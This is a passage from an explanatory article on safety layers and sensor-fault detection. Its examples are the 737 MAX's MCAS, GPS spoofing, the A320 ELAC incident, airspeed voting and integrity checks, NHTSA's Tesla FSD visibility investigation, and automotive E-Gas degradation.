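- It reset whenever the pilot used the electric trim switch, which moves the stabilizer back. If the measured angle was still high five seconds after the pilot let go of the switch, MCAS pushed the nose down again.
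- Each command moved the stabilizer by a set amount, however far it had already moved.

At low speed, one command could move the stabilizer 2.5 degrees nose-down in about nine seconds. If the pilots trim back 1.5 degrees after each command, the stabilizer has moved 4 degrees nose-down after four rounds. Eventually they can't hold the nose up with the control column alone.

Boeing had judged that several false activations were no worse than one. A joint review by several countries' aviation authorities, quoted in Satcom Guru's *flawed assumptions pave path to disaster* (2019), found that this judgement assumed the crew would fully undo each activation before the next. A pilot who did so would face the same problem each time, but the problem would grow if the pilot undid only part of each activation.

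Lion Air flight 610 crashed after taking off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. Mechanics had replaced one of its angle-of-attack sensors the day before. The replacement had an undetected bias of 21 degrees, according to *Indonesian aviation authority releases report on the Lion Air crash* (Keneally, 2019). Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after taking off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, MCAS acted on false readings from one sensor.

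MCAS had also activated on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight. That crew switched off power to the stabilizer's motor and reached their destination. The FAA took this as a sign that an average crew with no warning could identify the problem and deal with it. On 7 November 2018 it ordered crews to use a revised procedure while it worked on a permanent solution, and the Ethiopian crash happened four months later.

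The reasoning was weak because one crew's success shows that recovery is possible, but not how often crews will manage it. The data recorders later showed that the moving stabilizer and the many alarms set off by the same sensor had overwhelmed both accident crews. The FAA afterwards required that safe flight not depend on how quickly a crew carries out a procedure.

### Why the disagreement alert did not work

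Boeing intended every 737 MAX to have an alert, AOA DISAGREE, for this kind of fault. It appears on both pilots' displays when the two angle-of-attack sensors differ by more than 10 degrees for over 10 seconds. But the software linked the alert to an optional angle-of-attack gauge, so the alert never appeared on aircraft without the gauge.

A 21-degree bias would have been more than enough to trigger the alert. World of Aviation reported that Indonesia's investigators listed the missing alert and the reliance on a single sensor among the factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash. The alert might have helped most on the ground, by directing the engineers who worked on the aircraft after the previous flight to the sensor.

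The alert's value in the air is less certain, because it would have told the pilots that the sensors disagreed but would not have stopped MCAS. Code7700, a pilot's website, points out that each of the two flight control computers had access to the other's data but that the design did not let it use them. It contrasts this with older systems that push the nose down in a stall, most of which have two sensors and may not push if the two disagree. Boeing's software could compare the sensors, but it used the comparison only for the alert and not to restrain MCAS.

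### The redesign and the 2026 requirement

The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020 with revised software.

| | Original MCAS | Revised MCAS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensors used | One | Both |
| If the sensors disagree | Carries on | Switches off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time |
| Repetition | Acts again after the pilot trims | Acts once, until the angle of attack has fallen again |
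| Total movement | A set amount each time, with no overall limit | Stops while the pilots can still hold the aircraft level with the column alone |

Software can detect when two sensors disagree but can't determine from their readings alone which one is wrong, so the revised MCAS fails open by switching off. That is tolerable because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. Tests for the FAA confirmed that the MAX's basic stall behaviour meets the rules with or without MCAS.

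The AOA DISAGREE alert requires a larger difference between the angle-of-attack sensors than the MCAS shutoff does. If the sensors differ by 7 degrees, MCAS switches off and a SPEED TRIM FAIL light comes on, but AOA DISAGREE does not appear.

The revised MCAS treats a broken wire differently, because the unit that processes the sensor's signal can detect an electrical fault and mark the reading as invalid. MCAS then ignores that sensor and continues with the other one. If the second sensor also fails on the same flight, which the FAA considers extremely improbable, MCAS can make only one movement of at most 2.5 degrees.

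US law now requires a further improvement, a "synthetic enhanced angle-of-attack system". It uses software instead of a third sensor. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes five checks on the two existing vanes, the small fins that turn with the airflow. Each check compares a vane's behaviour with what is expected at some point in the flight. For example, a vane should swing briefly to a high angle as the aircraft lifts off, then settle near zero once the aircraft has built up speed. A vane struck by a bird may jump to a very high angle and stop drawing current for its heater.

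If a vane fails a check, the software blocks its data or substitutes a default value, and the pilots see an AOA FAIL message that identifies the left or right vane. Unlike a comparison of the two vanes, this can show which one is wrong. Pilots also get a switch to silence the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The false readings had set it off in both accidents.

Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records and concluded that the new checks would have caught every angle-of-attack sensor failure in them. The search is good evidence about past kinds of failure but offers little evidence about new ones. The fault on Qantas 72 was of a kind that neither manufacturer had seen before.

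The FAA certified the MAX 10, the first model with the system, on 20 October 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). Certification started two deadlines for the whole MAX family, summarised in PolicyRisk's *FAA Still Making Boeing 737 MAX Jump Through Safety Hoops*. After one year, newly built aircraft must have the system and a means of shutting off false stall and overspeed alerts. After three years, no MAX may fly without both. Older aircraft can therefore fly without the new checks until October 2029, though Boeing plans to offer a retrofit.

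### Falsified positions and terrain warnings

GPS spoofing can give a safety layer a false position even when all its sensors work properly. An airliner's terrain warning system, for example, takes the aircraft's position, usually from satellites, and looks up the ground ahead in a stored map. If the projected path comes too close to the ground, a voice calls "pull up".

Suppose an aircraft is flying 2,000 feet above the sea, and a spoofed signal moves its computed position over an 1,800-foot hill. The map is correct and the receiver is working as designed, but the system calculates that the aircraft is 200 feet above the ground and sounds the warning.

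Although the system can only warn, a false alarm can cause a violent and unnecessary climb, perhaps towards other traffic. Pilots train to climb hard as soon as they hear this warning, because in cloud or at night they may have no time to check it. Airlines generally let them hold back only if they can see in daylight that no ground is near.

Crews can switch off, or inhibit, the part of the system that uses the map, but they then lose the warning of high ground ahead. More basic warnings still work, using a radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio waves off the ground directly below. The altimeter can detect ground rising under the aircraft, but the warning may come too late if the aircraft is flying towards a steep mountainside. The crew may also forget to switch the map function back on before descending, which leaves them without its warnings even after the spoofing has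 ended.

The radio altimeter could help reveal the false position before anyone switches anything off. In the example, it reads 2,000 feet, while the map and the spoofed position imply 200 feet. A second satellite receiver would be much less useful because it would pick up the same false signal.

### The A320 pitch-down of October 2025

Comparing sensors does not help if the data are corrupted later, inside the flight computer. This may have happened on 30 October 2025 to JetBlue flight 1230, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark. The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without any command from the pilots.

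A JetBlue A320 dropped for four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to preliminary information from the US authorities in BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*. The same information indicates that the drop probably occurred as control switched from one elevator and aileron computer (ELAC) to another. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four cabin crew suffered minor injuries, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report of 29 January 2026, as described in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*. AeroInside also quotes JetBlue's defect report, which identified the second ELAC as the cause, and the airline replaced that computer.

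Airbus announced in late November 2025 that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls need. Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reported that regulators concluded other aircraft might be at risk. The regulators ordered airlines to modify aircraft with the affected version of the ELAC and not to install that version again. About 6,000 aircraft needed the change, which for most meant going back to earlier software.

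The ATSB had warned of this hazard in its report on Qantas 72. A high-energy particle from the atmosphere can strike a chip and alter the data stored in it. The bureau considered whether such a strike had triggered the unit's fault on that flight but found too little evidence to decide. The cause is similarly uncertain in the JetBlue case. Airbus has explained how a particle could have corrupted the data, but the preliminary findings do not establish that one did.

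### Matching authority to evidence

A safety layer's authority is how much it can do to the system it protects. A designer can make that authority depend on the number of independent readings that support an action.

Let p be the chance per flight hour that a sensor falsely reports danger. A layer that acts on one sensor intervenes falsely at rate p. If two sensors must agree, and a fraction β of their failures have a common cause, the rate is roughly p² + βp. If p is 10⁻⁵ and the sensors fail independently (β = 0), requiring agreement cuts false interventions from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. But if only 1% of failures have a common cause, the rate is about 10⁻⁷, a thousand times higher than with independent sensors. A third sensor of the same type then adds little, but a different type, such as the radio altimeter in the terrain example, may help a lot.

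The guidance that the ATSB cites sets a limit between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ per hour for a failure as severe as the one on Qantas 72. In this example, one sensor would not be reliable enough to justify a command that could throw passengers against the ceiling, though it might justify a warning.

Requiring agreement also means that the protection stops working if either sensor fails. If the probability of such a failure is also p for each sensor, the protection is lost about twice as often as with one sensor. The revised MCAS can work this way because losing MCAS is tolerable. Where losing the protection would be dangerous, designers need a third reading so that the layer can keep working after one fails.

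A layer's authority depends on the size of its commands, how long they last, whether they can repeat, whether the pilot can override them, and when the layer is allowed to act. The A330's stall protection could override the captain completely, but other limits kept the error survivable. Below 500 feet, the protection needed two seconds of high readings before it acted, and the computers rejected any unit that was wrong for more than one second, so spikes from a single unit could not trigger it near the ground. The other nose-down function worked only at high speed with the wheels and flaps up. After two drops, the computers had changed to alternate law, which removed the stall protection. For these reasons, the ATSB thought it very unlikely that the flaw could have destroyed an aircraft.

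The original MCAS had almost the reverse arrangement. Pilots could interrupt each command with a switch on the control wheel, which may have made the system look weak. But MCAS could repeat its commands without limit, soon after take-off, for as long as one sensor was wrong. Its total authority was therefore much greater than a single command's, and a safety assessment that looked at one activation at a time would have underestimated it.

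A sensible rule is to let one unconfirmed reading trigger a warning or a small action that the operator can undo, and to reserve large or repeated actions for when readings from different kinds of source agree. The layer should also reduce its authority during operation if it loses one of those readings. The revised MCAS does not follow this rule strictly, since it can still make its full single movement after an electrical fault has left it with one sensor. That exception is reasonable because a single 2.5-degree movement still leaves the pilots able to control the aircraft.

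## How can a safety layer tell that its readings are wrong?

A layer can reduce its authority after losing a sensor only if it detects the loss. It has no access to the true value, so every health check compares a reading with a fixed limit, the previous reading, another sensor or a prediction. Each of these comparisons misses some faults. The blocked airspeed probes of Air France 447 make a good test case, because the BEA worked out how a blockage affects the rest of the aircraft's data.

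### Range and rate checks

A range check rejects values that cannot be real. Industrial sensors often send their measurement as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps. A measurement of zero is sent as 4 milliamps, so a broken wire, which carries no current, gives a reading outside the range. A range check cannot detect a broken wire on the lorry's pulse counter, because the counter receives no pulses whether the wire is broken or the lorry has stopped.

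A rate check measures how fast the reading changes. One of the A330's checks responds when the airspeed falls by more than 30 knots in a second. That would be a deceleration of about 15 m/s², over one and a half times gravity, and an airliner in cruise can't slow down that fast. A much lower threshold would catch more faults, but gusts would also trigger it.

Slow faults get past a rate check. If ice took 30 seconds to bring the reading from 272 knots to 97, the fall would average about six knots per second. A sudden fault can also get past a check that compares each reading only with the one before, because the reading may hold steady at 97 knots after the drop. The layer has to keep rejecting the readings until other evidence shows that the sensor has recovered.

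To detect a frozen sensor, a safety layer has to check for too little change. Most real measurements jitter slightly, so a long run of identical values is suspicious. But an aircraft's angle of attack hardly varies in steady cruise, so a frozen vane that measures it may look normal until the aircraft slows down.

### When two wrong sensors outvote a correct one

Voting compares several sensors that measure the same quantity. If two of three readings are correct, the median of all three lies between those two, however wrong the third is. With five sensors, the median stays within the range of the correct readings even if two are wrong.

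With three sensors, the guarantee no longer holds once two readings are wrong. If two probes are blocked as in the BEA's icing example, the readings are 272, 97 and 97 knots, and the median is 97. The computers reject the correct 272 as the outlier and average the other two, which again gives 97. The two remaining readings match exactly, even though the aircraft could not stay in the air at that speed.

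The check for disagreement between the last two sensors also passes, because the difference between their readings is zero. More voting cannot fix this, so the layer needs evidence other than the number of sensors on each side.

### Common-cause failure

Voting works well only when sensors fail independently. Suppose each of three probes has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten has a cause that affects all three. The vote will then be wrong on about 1 flight in 10,000. Using five identical probes would barely change this, because the shared cause would affect all five.

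The A330's three airspeed systems had separate heater controls, and the BEA found no fault in them. But all three probes were flying through the same air, and the ice crystals exceeded what their design could handle.

The standby instruments bypass the main air data computers but take their pressure from the third system's probes. They protect the pilots from a computer failure but not from ice, so they did not add a fourth independent measurement of airspeed. Independence is relative to a particular cause of failure, and a designer has to check each cause separately. On Qantas flight 72, the shared cause was a software specification.

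Inspection may not reveal the weakness either. Ice crystals bounce off the outside of a probe and collect inside, so the crew sees no ice on it. The blockage generally clears after a minute or two, which leaves little for a mechanic to find on the ground.

Designers can mix manufacturers as well as kinds of sensor, as EASA required for the A330's probes after the accident, though two designs may still share a limit. Software can have the same problem. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses systems in which one learned model both predicts what an action will do and evaluates the result, and warns that shared representations and training data can make the prediction and the evaluation fail together.

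### Comparing a reading with physics

A safety layer can also use other measurements to predict what a sensor should read. Engineers call the difference between the reading y and the prediction ŷ a residual, r = y − ŷ. A large residual means that the sensor, the other measurements or the prediction is wrong.

A safety layer can use wind for one such check on airspeed. An aircraft's ground speed is its true airspeed plus any tailwind or minus any headwind. In the BEA's example, an aircraft with a true airspeed of 461 knots flies into a 30-knot headwind, so its ground speed is 461 − 30 = 431 knots. The displayed airspeed is lower, at 272 knots, because the air at that height is thin. The inertial units measure ground speed from the aircraft's accelerations, without the Pitot tubes.

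When ice blocks a probe, the calculated true airspeed falls to 182 knots but the ground speed stays at 431. The computer attributes the difference to a tailwind of 431 − 182 = 249 knots. A 30-knot headwind can't turn into a 249-knot tailwind within seconds, so a safety layer can tell that a reading is wrong.

Comparing current wind readings with earlier ones can overturn a majority vote. Each of the three air data systems calculates wind separately. With two probes blocked, two systems show a tailwind of 249 knots and the third shows a headwind of 30 knots. Only the headwind matches what all three showed a minute earlier, so the minority reading is correct.

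Outside air temperature provides a similar check. Air warms as it is brought to rest against a thermometer, so the computers correct the measured temperature T_m to get the outside temperature T:

T = T_m / (1 + 0.2M²)

Here M is the Mach number and the temperatures are in kelvin. At Mach 0.8 and −54°C outside, the thermometer measures about 247 K. If the Mach reading drops to 0.3, the same 247 K gives an outside temperature of about −30°C (the BEA's figure is −31°C), so the air seems to have warmed by over 20 degrees at once.

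The aircraft's weight provides another check. At a fixed angle of attack, lift is roughly proportional to the square of the indicated speed. A real drop from 272 knots to 97 would leave about an eighth of the lift, and the accelerometers would detect the loss immediately.

The table applies each check to two blocked probes when the true speed is 272 knots. The 150-knot limit is illustrative.

| Check | Both readings fall to 97 within a second | Both readings fall to 97 over 30 seconds |
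| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed range that allows take-off speeds | Misses it | Misses it |
| Minimum of 150 knots in cruise | Catches it | Catches it once the readings pass 150 |
| Fall of more than 30 knots in a second | Catches it | Misses it |
| Median vote | Rejects the correct sensor | Rejects the correct sensor |
| Change in calculated wind | Catches it | Catches it if the layer remembers the earlier wind |
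| Lift compared with weight | Catches it | Catches it as the error grows |

Even if all three airspeed probes ice up equally and their readings agree, a safety layer could detect the fault by comparing altitudes. The false Mach number lowers the indicated altitude by 300 to 350 feet on systems 1 and 2 but by only about 80 feet on system 3, whose pressure sensors are in a different position. The altitude readings could therefore differ by more than 200 feet.

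Physical checks are worse at catching small errors. A probe that reads 10 knots low produces much the same evidence as a 10-knot change in the wind. Tightening the threshold to catch the faulty probe would cause false alarms whenever the aircraft crossed the edge of a jet stream.

### Replacing a lost airspeed

The equations used to detect a bad reading can also supply a substitute. The simplest method is to assume that the wind has not changed. With a ground speed of 431 knots and a last known headwind of 30 knots, the estimated true airspeed is 461 knots. If the headwind has changed by 20 knots, the estimate is off by 20 knots, or about 12 knots of indicated airspeed on the pilot's display. That would often be good enough for a blockage lasting a minute or two, but the estimate gets worse as the aircraft moves into different air.

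Lift gives an estimate that does not depend on remembering the wind. In steady level flight, lift equals weight W:

W = ½ρV²S·C_L, so V = √(2W / (ρS·C_L))

Here ρ is the air density, S the wing area and V the true airspeed. The lift coefficient C_L depends mainly on the angle of attack and the flap position. A computer that has the weight and the angle of attack can therefore calculate the speed without a Pitot tube.

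Airbus used angle of attack in this way for its Back-Up Speed Scale. When the pilots switch off all three air data units, coloured bands replace the normal speed display. The pilots keep the aircraft in the green band, between too slow and too fast. The altitude comes from satellite navigation.

Such an estimate is only accurate enough to be shown as a coloured band. Suppose the lift coefficient C_L is 0.5 and rises by 0.1 for each degree of angle of attack. If the angle-of-attack sensor reads one degree too high, the calculated speed will be about 9% too low, or roughly 24 knots at 272 knots.

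Airbus restricted the Back-Up Speed Scale to altitudes below 25,000 feet, so this fallback would not have suited Air France 447 in cruise. The pilots also had to realise that their airspeed readings were wrong before they could turn the scale on, and in four of the BEA's 13 earlier cases the crew did not realise this.

Airbus later automated the switch. On the A350, which entered service in 2015, computers check the speed sources and can switch the displays to a back-up speed without waiting for the pilots to find the fault. The back-up speed appears on an ordinary numerical scale.

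Automatic switching doesn't depend on the crew's diagnosis, but it relies more on the angle-of-attack sensors. Those can freeze too, and on Qantas 72 one unit's angle-of-attack data contained the dangerous spikes. While both sensors work, the layer can also check airspeed against angle of attack. It loses that check once it calculates one from the other, because the two then always agree.

### Integrity monitoring in satellite navigation

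Satellite navigation goes further than the checks above by bounding the error that might go undetected. A receiver measures its distance from each satellite and needs four satellites to solve for its three position coordinates and its clock error. It can detect an inconsistent measurement with a fifth satellite and identify the bad satellite with a sixth.

With six satellites, for example, the receiver can calculate six positions, leaving out a different satellite each time. If the measured distance to one satellite is wrong by 500 metres, only the position calculated without that satellite will fit its measurements well.

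Aviation standards define three terms for deciding whether a position is safe to use:

- The protection level is a bound on the position error that the receiver calculates from the satellites' geometry and the expected measurement errors. The true error should exceed it without an alarm only with some very small probability, typically about 10⁻⁷ per hour in cruise.
- The alert limit is the largest error that the current operation can tolerate.
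- The time to alert is the longest allowed delay between the error passing the limit and the pilot receiving a warning.

The International Civil Aviation Organization sets stricter values as an aircraft nears the ground.

| Phase of flight | Horizontal alert limit | Time to alert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cruise over land | 3.7 km | 5 minutes |
| Approach without vertical guidance | 556 m | 10 seconds |
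| Category I precision approach | 40 m | 6 seconds |

If the protection level is 300 metres, the position is acceptable for the first two phases but not for the precision approach. Even if the true error is only five metres, the receiver has to warn the pilot, because it can't rule out an error larger than 40 metres. This is a better health check than "working" or "failed", since the same sensor can be good enough for one task but not for another.

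The bound assumes that most of the satellite signals are genuine. A spoofer that imitates all of them consistently can produce a position that is several miles off but fits every measurement. The residuals and the protection level are then both small. Detecting the error requires a source outside the satellite system, such as the inertial units or the radio altimeter in the terrain example.

### Why most alarms may be false

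A check can be very accurate and still give mostly false alarms if the fault is rare. Suppose a sensor fault occurs in one of every 10,000 hours. The check detects 99% of the faults and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of the hours without one.

In a million hours there are 100 faults, and the check detects 99 of them. The other 999,900 hours produce about 1,000 false alarms. So about 9% of the alarms are real, or 99 / (99 + 1,000).

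Catching every fault would raise the share to only 9.1%. Cutting false alarms by a factor of 10 would raise it to about 50%, and cutting them by a factor of 100 would raise it to 91%.

A second check can filter out many false alarms. Suppose the layer raises an alarm only when both checks detect a fault, and the second detects 90% of faults and gives false alarms in 1% of fault-free hours. If the two checks err independently, about 90% of the remaining alarms are real. However, the pair catches only 89% of faults, and the layer may have to wait for the second result.

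How often an alarm is right depends on the surroundings as well as on the check's accuracy. In cloud full of ice crystals, the chance of a fault might be one in 100 hours, and the original check's alarms would then be right about 91% of the time. So a safety layer should give more weight to an airspeed alarm in icing conditions than in clear, warm air.

An alarm that is real 9% of the time is still useful, because it raises the probability of a fault from 0.01% to 9%. That could easily justify a closer look or a slightly tighter limit, though not a drastic intervention.

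### Detecting that a camera cannot see

Cameras are harder to check because valid images don't fall within a simple range. A layer can measure contrast or look for large saturated areas, which catches a covered lens or a direct view of the sun. To catch other problems, designers usually train a detector on examples.

One method is to train a classifier on images that people have labelled as foggy, dusty, dazzled or clear. It should do well on the conditions in its training data, but it may miss a form of glare that the data lacked. Another method is to measure how unfamiliar an image is. A neural network turns the image into a list of numbers, z, and the detector calculates its distance from typical training images:

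d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here μ is the average of z over the training images, and Σ describes how the numbers in z normally vary together. If d² exceeds a threshold, the detector raises an alarm.

This avoids having to list every possible fault in advance. But unfamiliarity is an imperfect sign of danger. A carnival float may be very unusual and perfectly visible, while a patch of glare that hides a stopped car may leave most of the image looking ordinary.

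False alarms are also a severe problem at video frame rates. If 1% of ordinary frames exceed the threshold and the camera takes 30 frames a second, a false alarm occurs about every three seconds. The designer can require the score to stay above the threshold for a full second before raising an alarm, but a car at 30 m/s travels 30 metres in that time. Some false alarms would still get through, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and tend to produce the same mistake.

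### Tesla's degradation detector

The best-documented dispute over such a detector concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). FSD steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it and take over when necessary. It senses the road only with cameras. Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021 and, as part of that change, developed a degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver.

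The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating on 17 October 2024. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) cites four crashes that happened after a car entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. One of the cars struck and killed a pedestrian.

By March 2026 the count was nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* describes as a required step before the agency can seek a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

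NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, the detector either missed common conditions that impaired the cameras or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. In Tesla's answers, the agency found more crashes in similar conditions, again with no detection or too little warning. In each of those, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

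That combination looks like a common-cause failure. If the detector uses the same images as the driving software, glare can hide the car ahead and also weaken the evidence that something is hidden. This is an inference, because NHTSA has not published how the detector works and has asked Tesla to describe the detector's logic.

Tesla reported a fatal crash of 28 November 2023 to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detector the next day. Tesla estimated that the update, if installed at the time, may have affected three of the nine crashes, though not necessarily prevented them. The estimate implies that the update would have made no difference to the other six. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency is concerned about both the original detector and the updated one.

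Nine crashes show one way the detector can fail, but not how often it fails. Calculating a miss rate would also require the number of correct warnings and the number of misses that did not end in a crash. NHTSA also believes crashes could have been under-reported, because Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying them uniformly.

NHTSA asked Tesla for much of the missing evidence in a letter dated 2 July 2026 (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*). It requested counts of correct alarms, false alarms, misses and correct silences for two versions of the detector, which Tesla calls "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It also asked for the alarm thresholds and the number of training and test examples that contain fog, glare or dust.

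In the letter, NHTSA also asks for figures similar to the time to alert in satellite navigation: how long the system takes to recognise reduced visibility after it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after that it disengages. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s towards a stationary vehicle in fog. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds covers 45 metres before braking, and stopping at 8 m/s² takes another 56. The driver needs about 100 metres in total, so an alert that comes when only 60 metres of road are visible is about 40 metres too late.

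In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asked why, and whether Tesla had tested how the change affected drivers' ability to recognise the need to intervene. It also asked how Tesla had reduced false detections and false braking related to poor visibility since April 2023, and whether this had led to more missed detections.

Too many false alarms would be an understandable reason to soften an alert, though we don't know that this was Tesla's reason. A softer alert would not reduce false alarms, and it would make a real one easier to miss. According to NHTSA, the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening.

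### Tesla's public position and the state of the investigation

Tesla warns in its owner's manual, on the page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, that low light, rain, snow, direct sun and fog "can significantly degrade performance".

Tesla has been more confident in its publicity. It posted on X that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". When another post stated that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". NHTSA listed 15 such examples and asked Tesla whether each implies more capability than the system has. The posts do not strictly contradict the manual, since a car can operate in fog and still perform badly there, but a driver could easily take them as reassurance.

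In Rev's transcript *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Musk defended the use of cameras by arguing that cameras with artificial neural networks will have the same strengths and weaknesses as eyes with biological ones. He accepted that accidents are more likely in a blizzard. The comparison is a reasonable argument for driving with cameras, but a weaker defense of the detector, because a driver dazzled by the sun usually notices that they can't see well.

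Musk has also argued that radar can make the car less safe. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes private messages in which he conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would beat cameras alone, but maintained that no such radar existed at the time and that ordinary radar "actually reduces signal/noise". Electrek's writer replied that such radars did exist, and Musk did not answer that point.

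Musk's objection is partly valid when the car must choose between two conflicting sensors in order to drive. A health check is easier because it doesn't have to determine which sensor is right. If radar detects a vehicle ahead and the cameras do not, the conflict is itself a reason to warn the driver. Fog and glare affect radar much less than cameras, so radar would be a fairly independent check. But radar also produces false echoes from bridges and signs, and Tesla has not published the error rates needed to tell whether it would improve the warnings overall.

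Tesla may have studied this question. During the first stage of the investigation, it gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers the document relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system and has asked for the related messages, technical reports and test records. Electrek is guessing from the title when it says the document almost certainly shows radar detecting hazards that cameras miss.

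Tesla proposes to address glare with "direct photon-counting", a change in how it processes camera data. According to NHTSA, Tesla said in April 2025 that this eliminates the degradation glare causes. The agency has asked for the test results and a list of the cars that have it. Even if it works against glare, it would not let cameras see through fog or dust.

Tesla's answers to NHTSA's 24 requests were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including the requests for the crash records and the "Radar Saves Us" material. The answers about the softened alert and the detector's error counts were still due in August. As of early December 2026, the investigation appears to be open, and NHTSA has not announced a recall over the detector.

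## How do cars degrade, and is stopping always safe?

A car that detects a bad sensor still has to get its occupants somewhere. An ordinary car usually goes into limp-home mode, in which the engine runs at reduced power and the driver keeps driving. An automated car may have no driver to rely on, so it has to stop itself. Both responses assume that a slower car is safer, but that depends on what is behind, beside or under the car.

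### Two sensors on one pedal

In most modern cars, the accelerator pedal controls the engine electronically rather than through a cable. Sensors measure the pedal's position, a computer calculates how much torque (turning force) the engine should produce, and a small motor opens the throttle valve to let in the right amount of air. If the computer read a resting pedal as fully pressed, the car would accelerate by itself.

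The pedal therefore has two position sensors, with separate power supplies and wiring. In a common arrangement, the first sensor's voltage should be twice the second's at every pedal position, for example 2.4 and 1.2 volts with the pedal halfway down. The computer checks that this ratio holds. A short circuit between the signal wires makes the two voltages equal, which breaks the ratio. If both sensors used the same scale, equal voltages would be normal and this check would miss the fault.

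When the two sensors disagree, the computer can use the lower reading. If one sensor reads 80% and the other 20%, using 20% at worst gives the driver too little power. The revised MCAS on the 737 MAX could not do this, because neither a high nor a low angle of attack is safe to assume.

### The three levels of E-Gas

The sensors can be healthy and the engine can still produce the wrong torque, because of a software bug or a damaged processor. German carmakers deal with this using a shared design called E-Gas. The blog post *E-gas Monitoring Concept* (2019) lists the companies as Audi, BMW, Porsche, VW and Daimler, and explains that they agreed on a standard after finding that their monitoring systems were already almost the same. The design has three levels:

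1. The function level reads the pedal, calculates the torque and controls the throttle, fuel and ignition. It also checks the sensors and motors.
2. The function monitoring level is separate software, usually on the same processor. It works out the highest torque that the pedal position permits, estimates the torque the engine is producing, and reacts if the second exceeds the first for too long.
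3. The controller monitoring level uses a separate chip. The chip keeps sending the main processor test questions, and the processor must return the right answer at the right time. After too many bad answers, the chip disables the throttle motor and fuel injection itself.

If the driver presses the pedal lightly, level 2 might allow 60 newton-metres of torque. A corrupted number in level 1 could make the engine produce 180. Level 2 would catch the difference even though both pedal sensors were correct. Level 3 needs its own chip because level 2 can't be trusted if its processor is faulty.

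All three levels still depend on the pedal. If a loose floor mat holds it down, both sensors correctly report that it is pressed, the engine delivers the torque that position permits, and the processor passes its tests. Many cars also let the brake override the accelerator, which gives the computer separate evidence of what the driver wants.

### From full torque to engine shut-off

As faults accumulate, the computer gives up power in steps. Details vary by manufacturer, but a typical sequence looks like this.

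| Fault | What the engine computer does | What the driver notices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Allows full torque | Normal driving |
| One pedal sensor fails | Uses the other, caps the torque and lets it rise only slowly | A warning light and sluggish acceleration |
| The throttle motor fails | Cuts its current, so that a spring holds the valve slightly open | Very little power and perhaps a rough engine |
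| Both pedal sensors fail | Ignores the pedal and holds the engine at or just above idle | No response to the pedal, and a crawl at best |
| Torque stays above the permitted level | Cuts the fuel above a low engine speed | An engine that cuts in and out |
| The processor fails its tests | Loses control to the separate chip, which disables the throttle and injection | A dead engine and several warning lights |

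If the throttle's electronics fail, a spring holds it slightly open, letting in enough air for the car to creep off the road. A throttle that snapped fully shut would stall the engine, and one that stayed where it was might be wide open.

The driver can still steer and brake if the engine stops, but in cars whose brake assistance uses engine vacuum, the brake pedal becomes much harder to push after one or two presses.

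### Safe states and time limits

ISO 26262 has four concepts for planning such a sequence.

- A *safe state* is an operating mode that carries no unreasonable risk after a failure.
- The *fault-tolerant time interval* is the shortest time in which a fault could lead to a hazardous event if nothing intervened.
- *Emergency operation* keeps the car safe between the reaction to a fault and the safe state, when the car cannot reach the safe state quickly enough.
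- The *warning and degradation strategy* sets out how the car will alert the driver to reduced functions, and how it will provide those functions on the way to the safe state.

The timeline below applies them to a short circuit that makes one pedal sensor read too high. The times are illustrative.

| Time after the fault | What happens | ISO 26262 concept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The sensor's voltage jumps | Fault |
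| 0 to 0.2 seconds | The computer sees the wrong ratio and waits to rule out a brief electrical glitch | Fault detection |
| 0.2 to 0.3 seconds | It switches to the lower reading, caps the torque and turns on a warning light | Fault reaction, following the warning and degradation strategy |
| 0.5 seconds | Without that reaction, the car could have hit something by now | End of the fault-tolerant time interval |
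| 0.3 seconds to several minutes | The driver continues at low power and looks for somewhere to stop | Emergency operation |
| After that | The car is parked with the engine off | Safe state |

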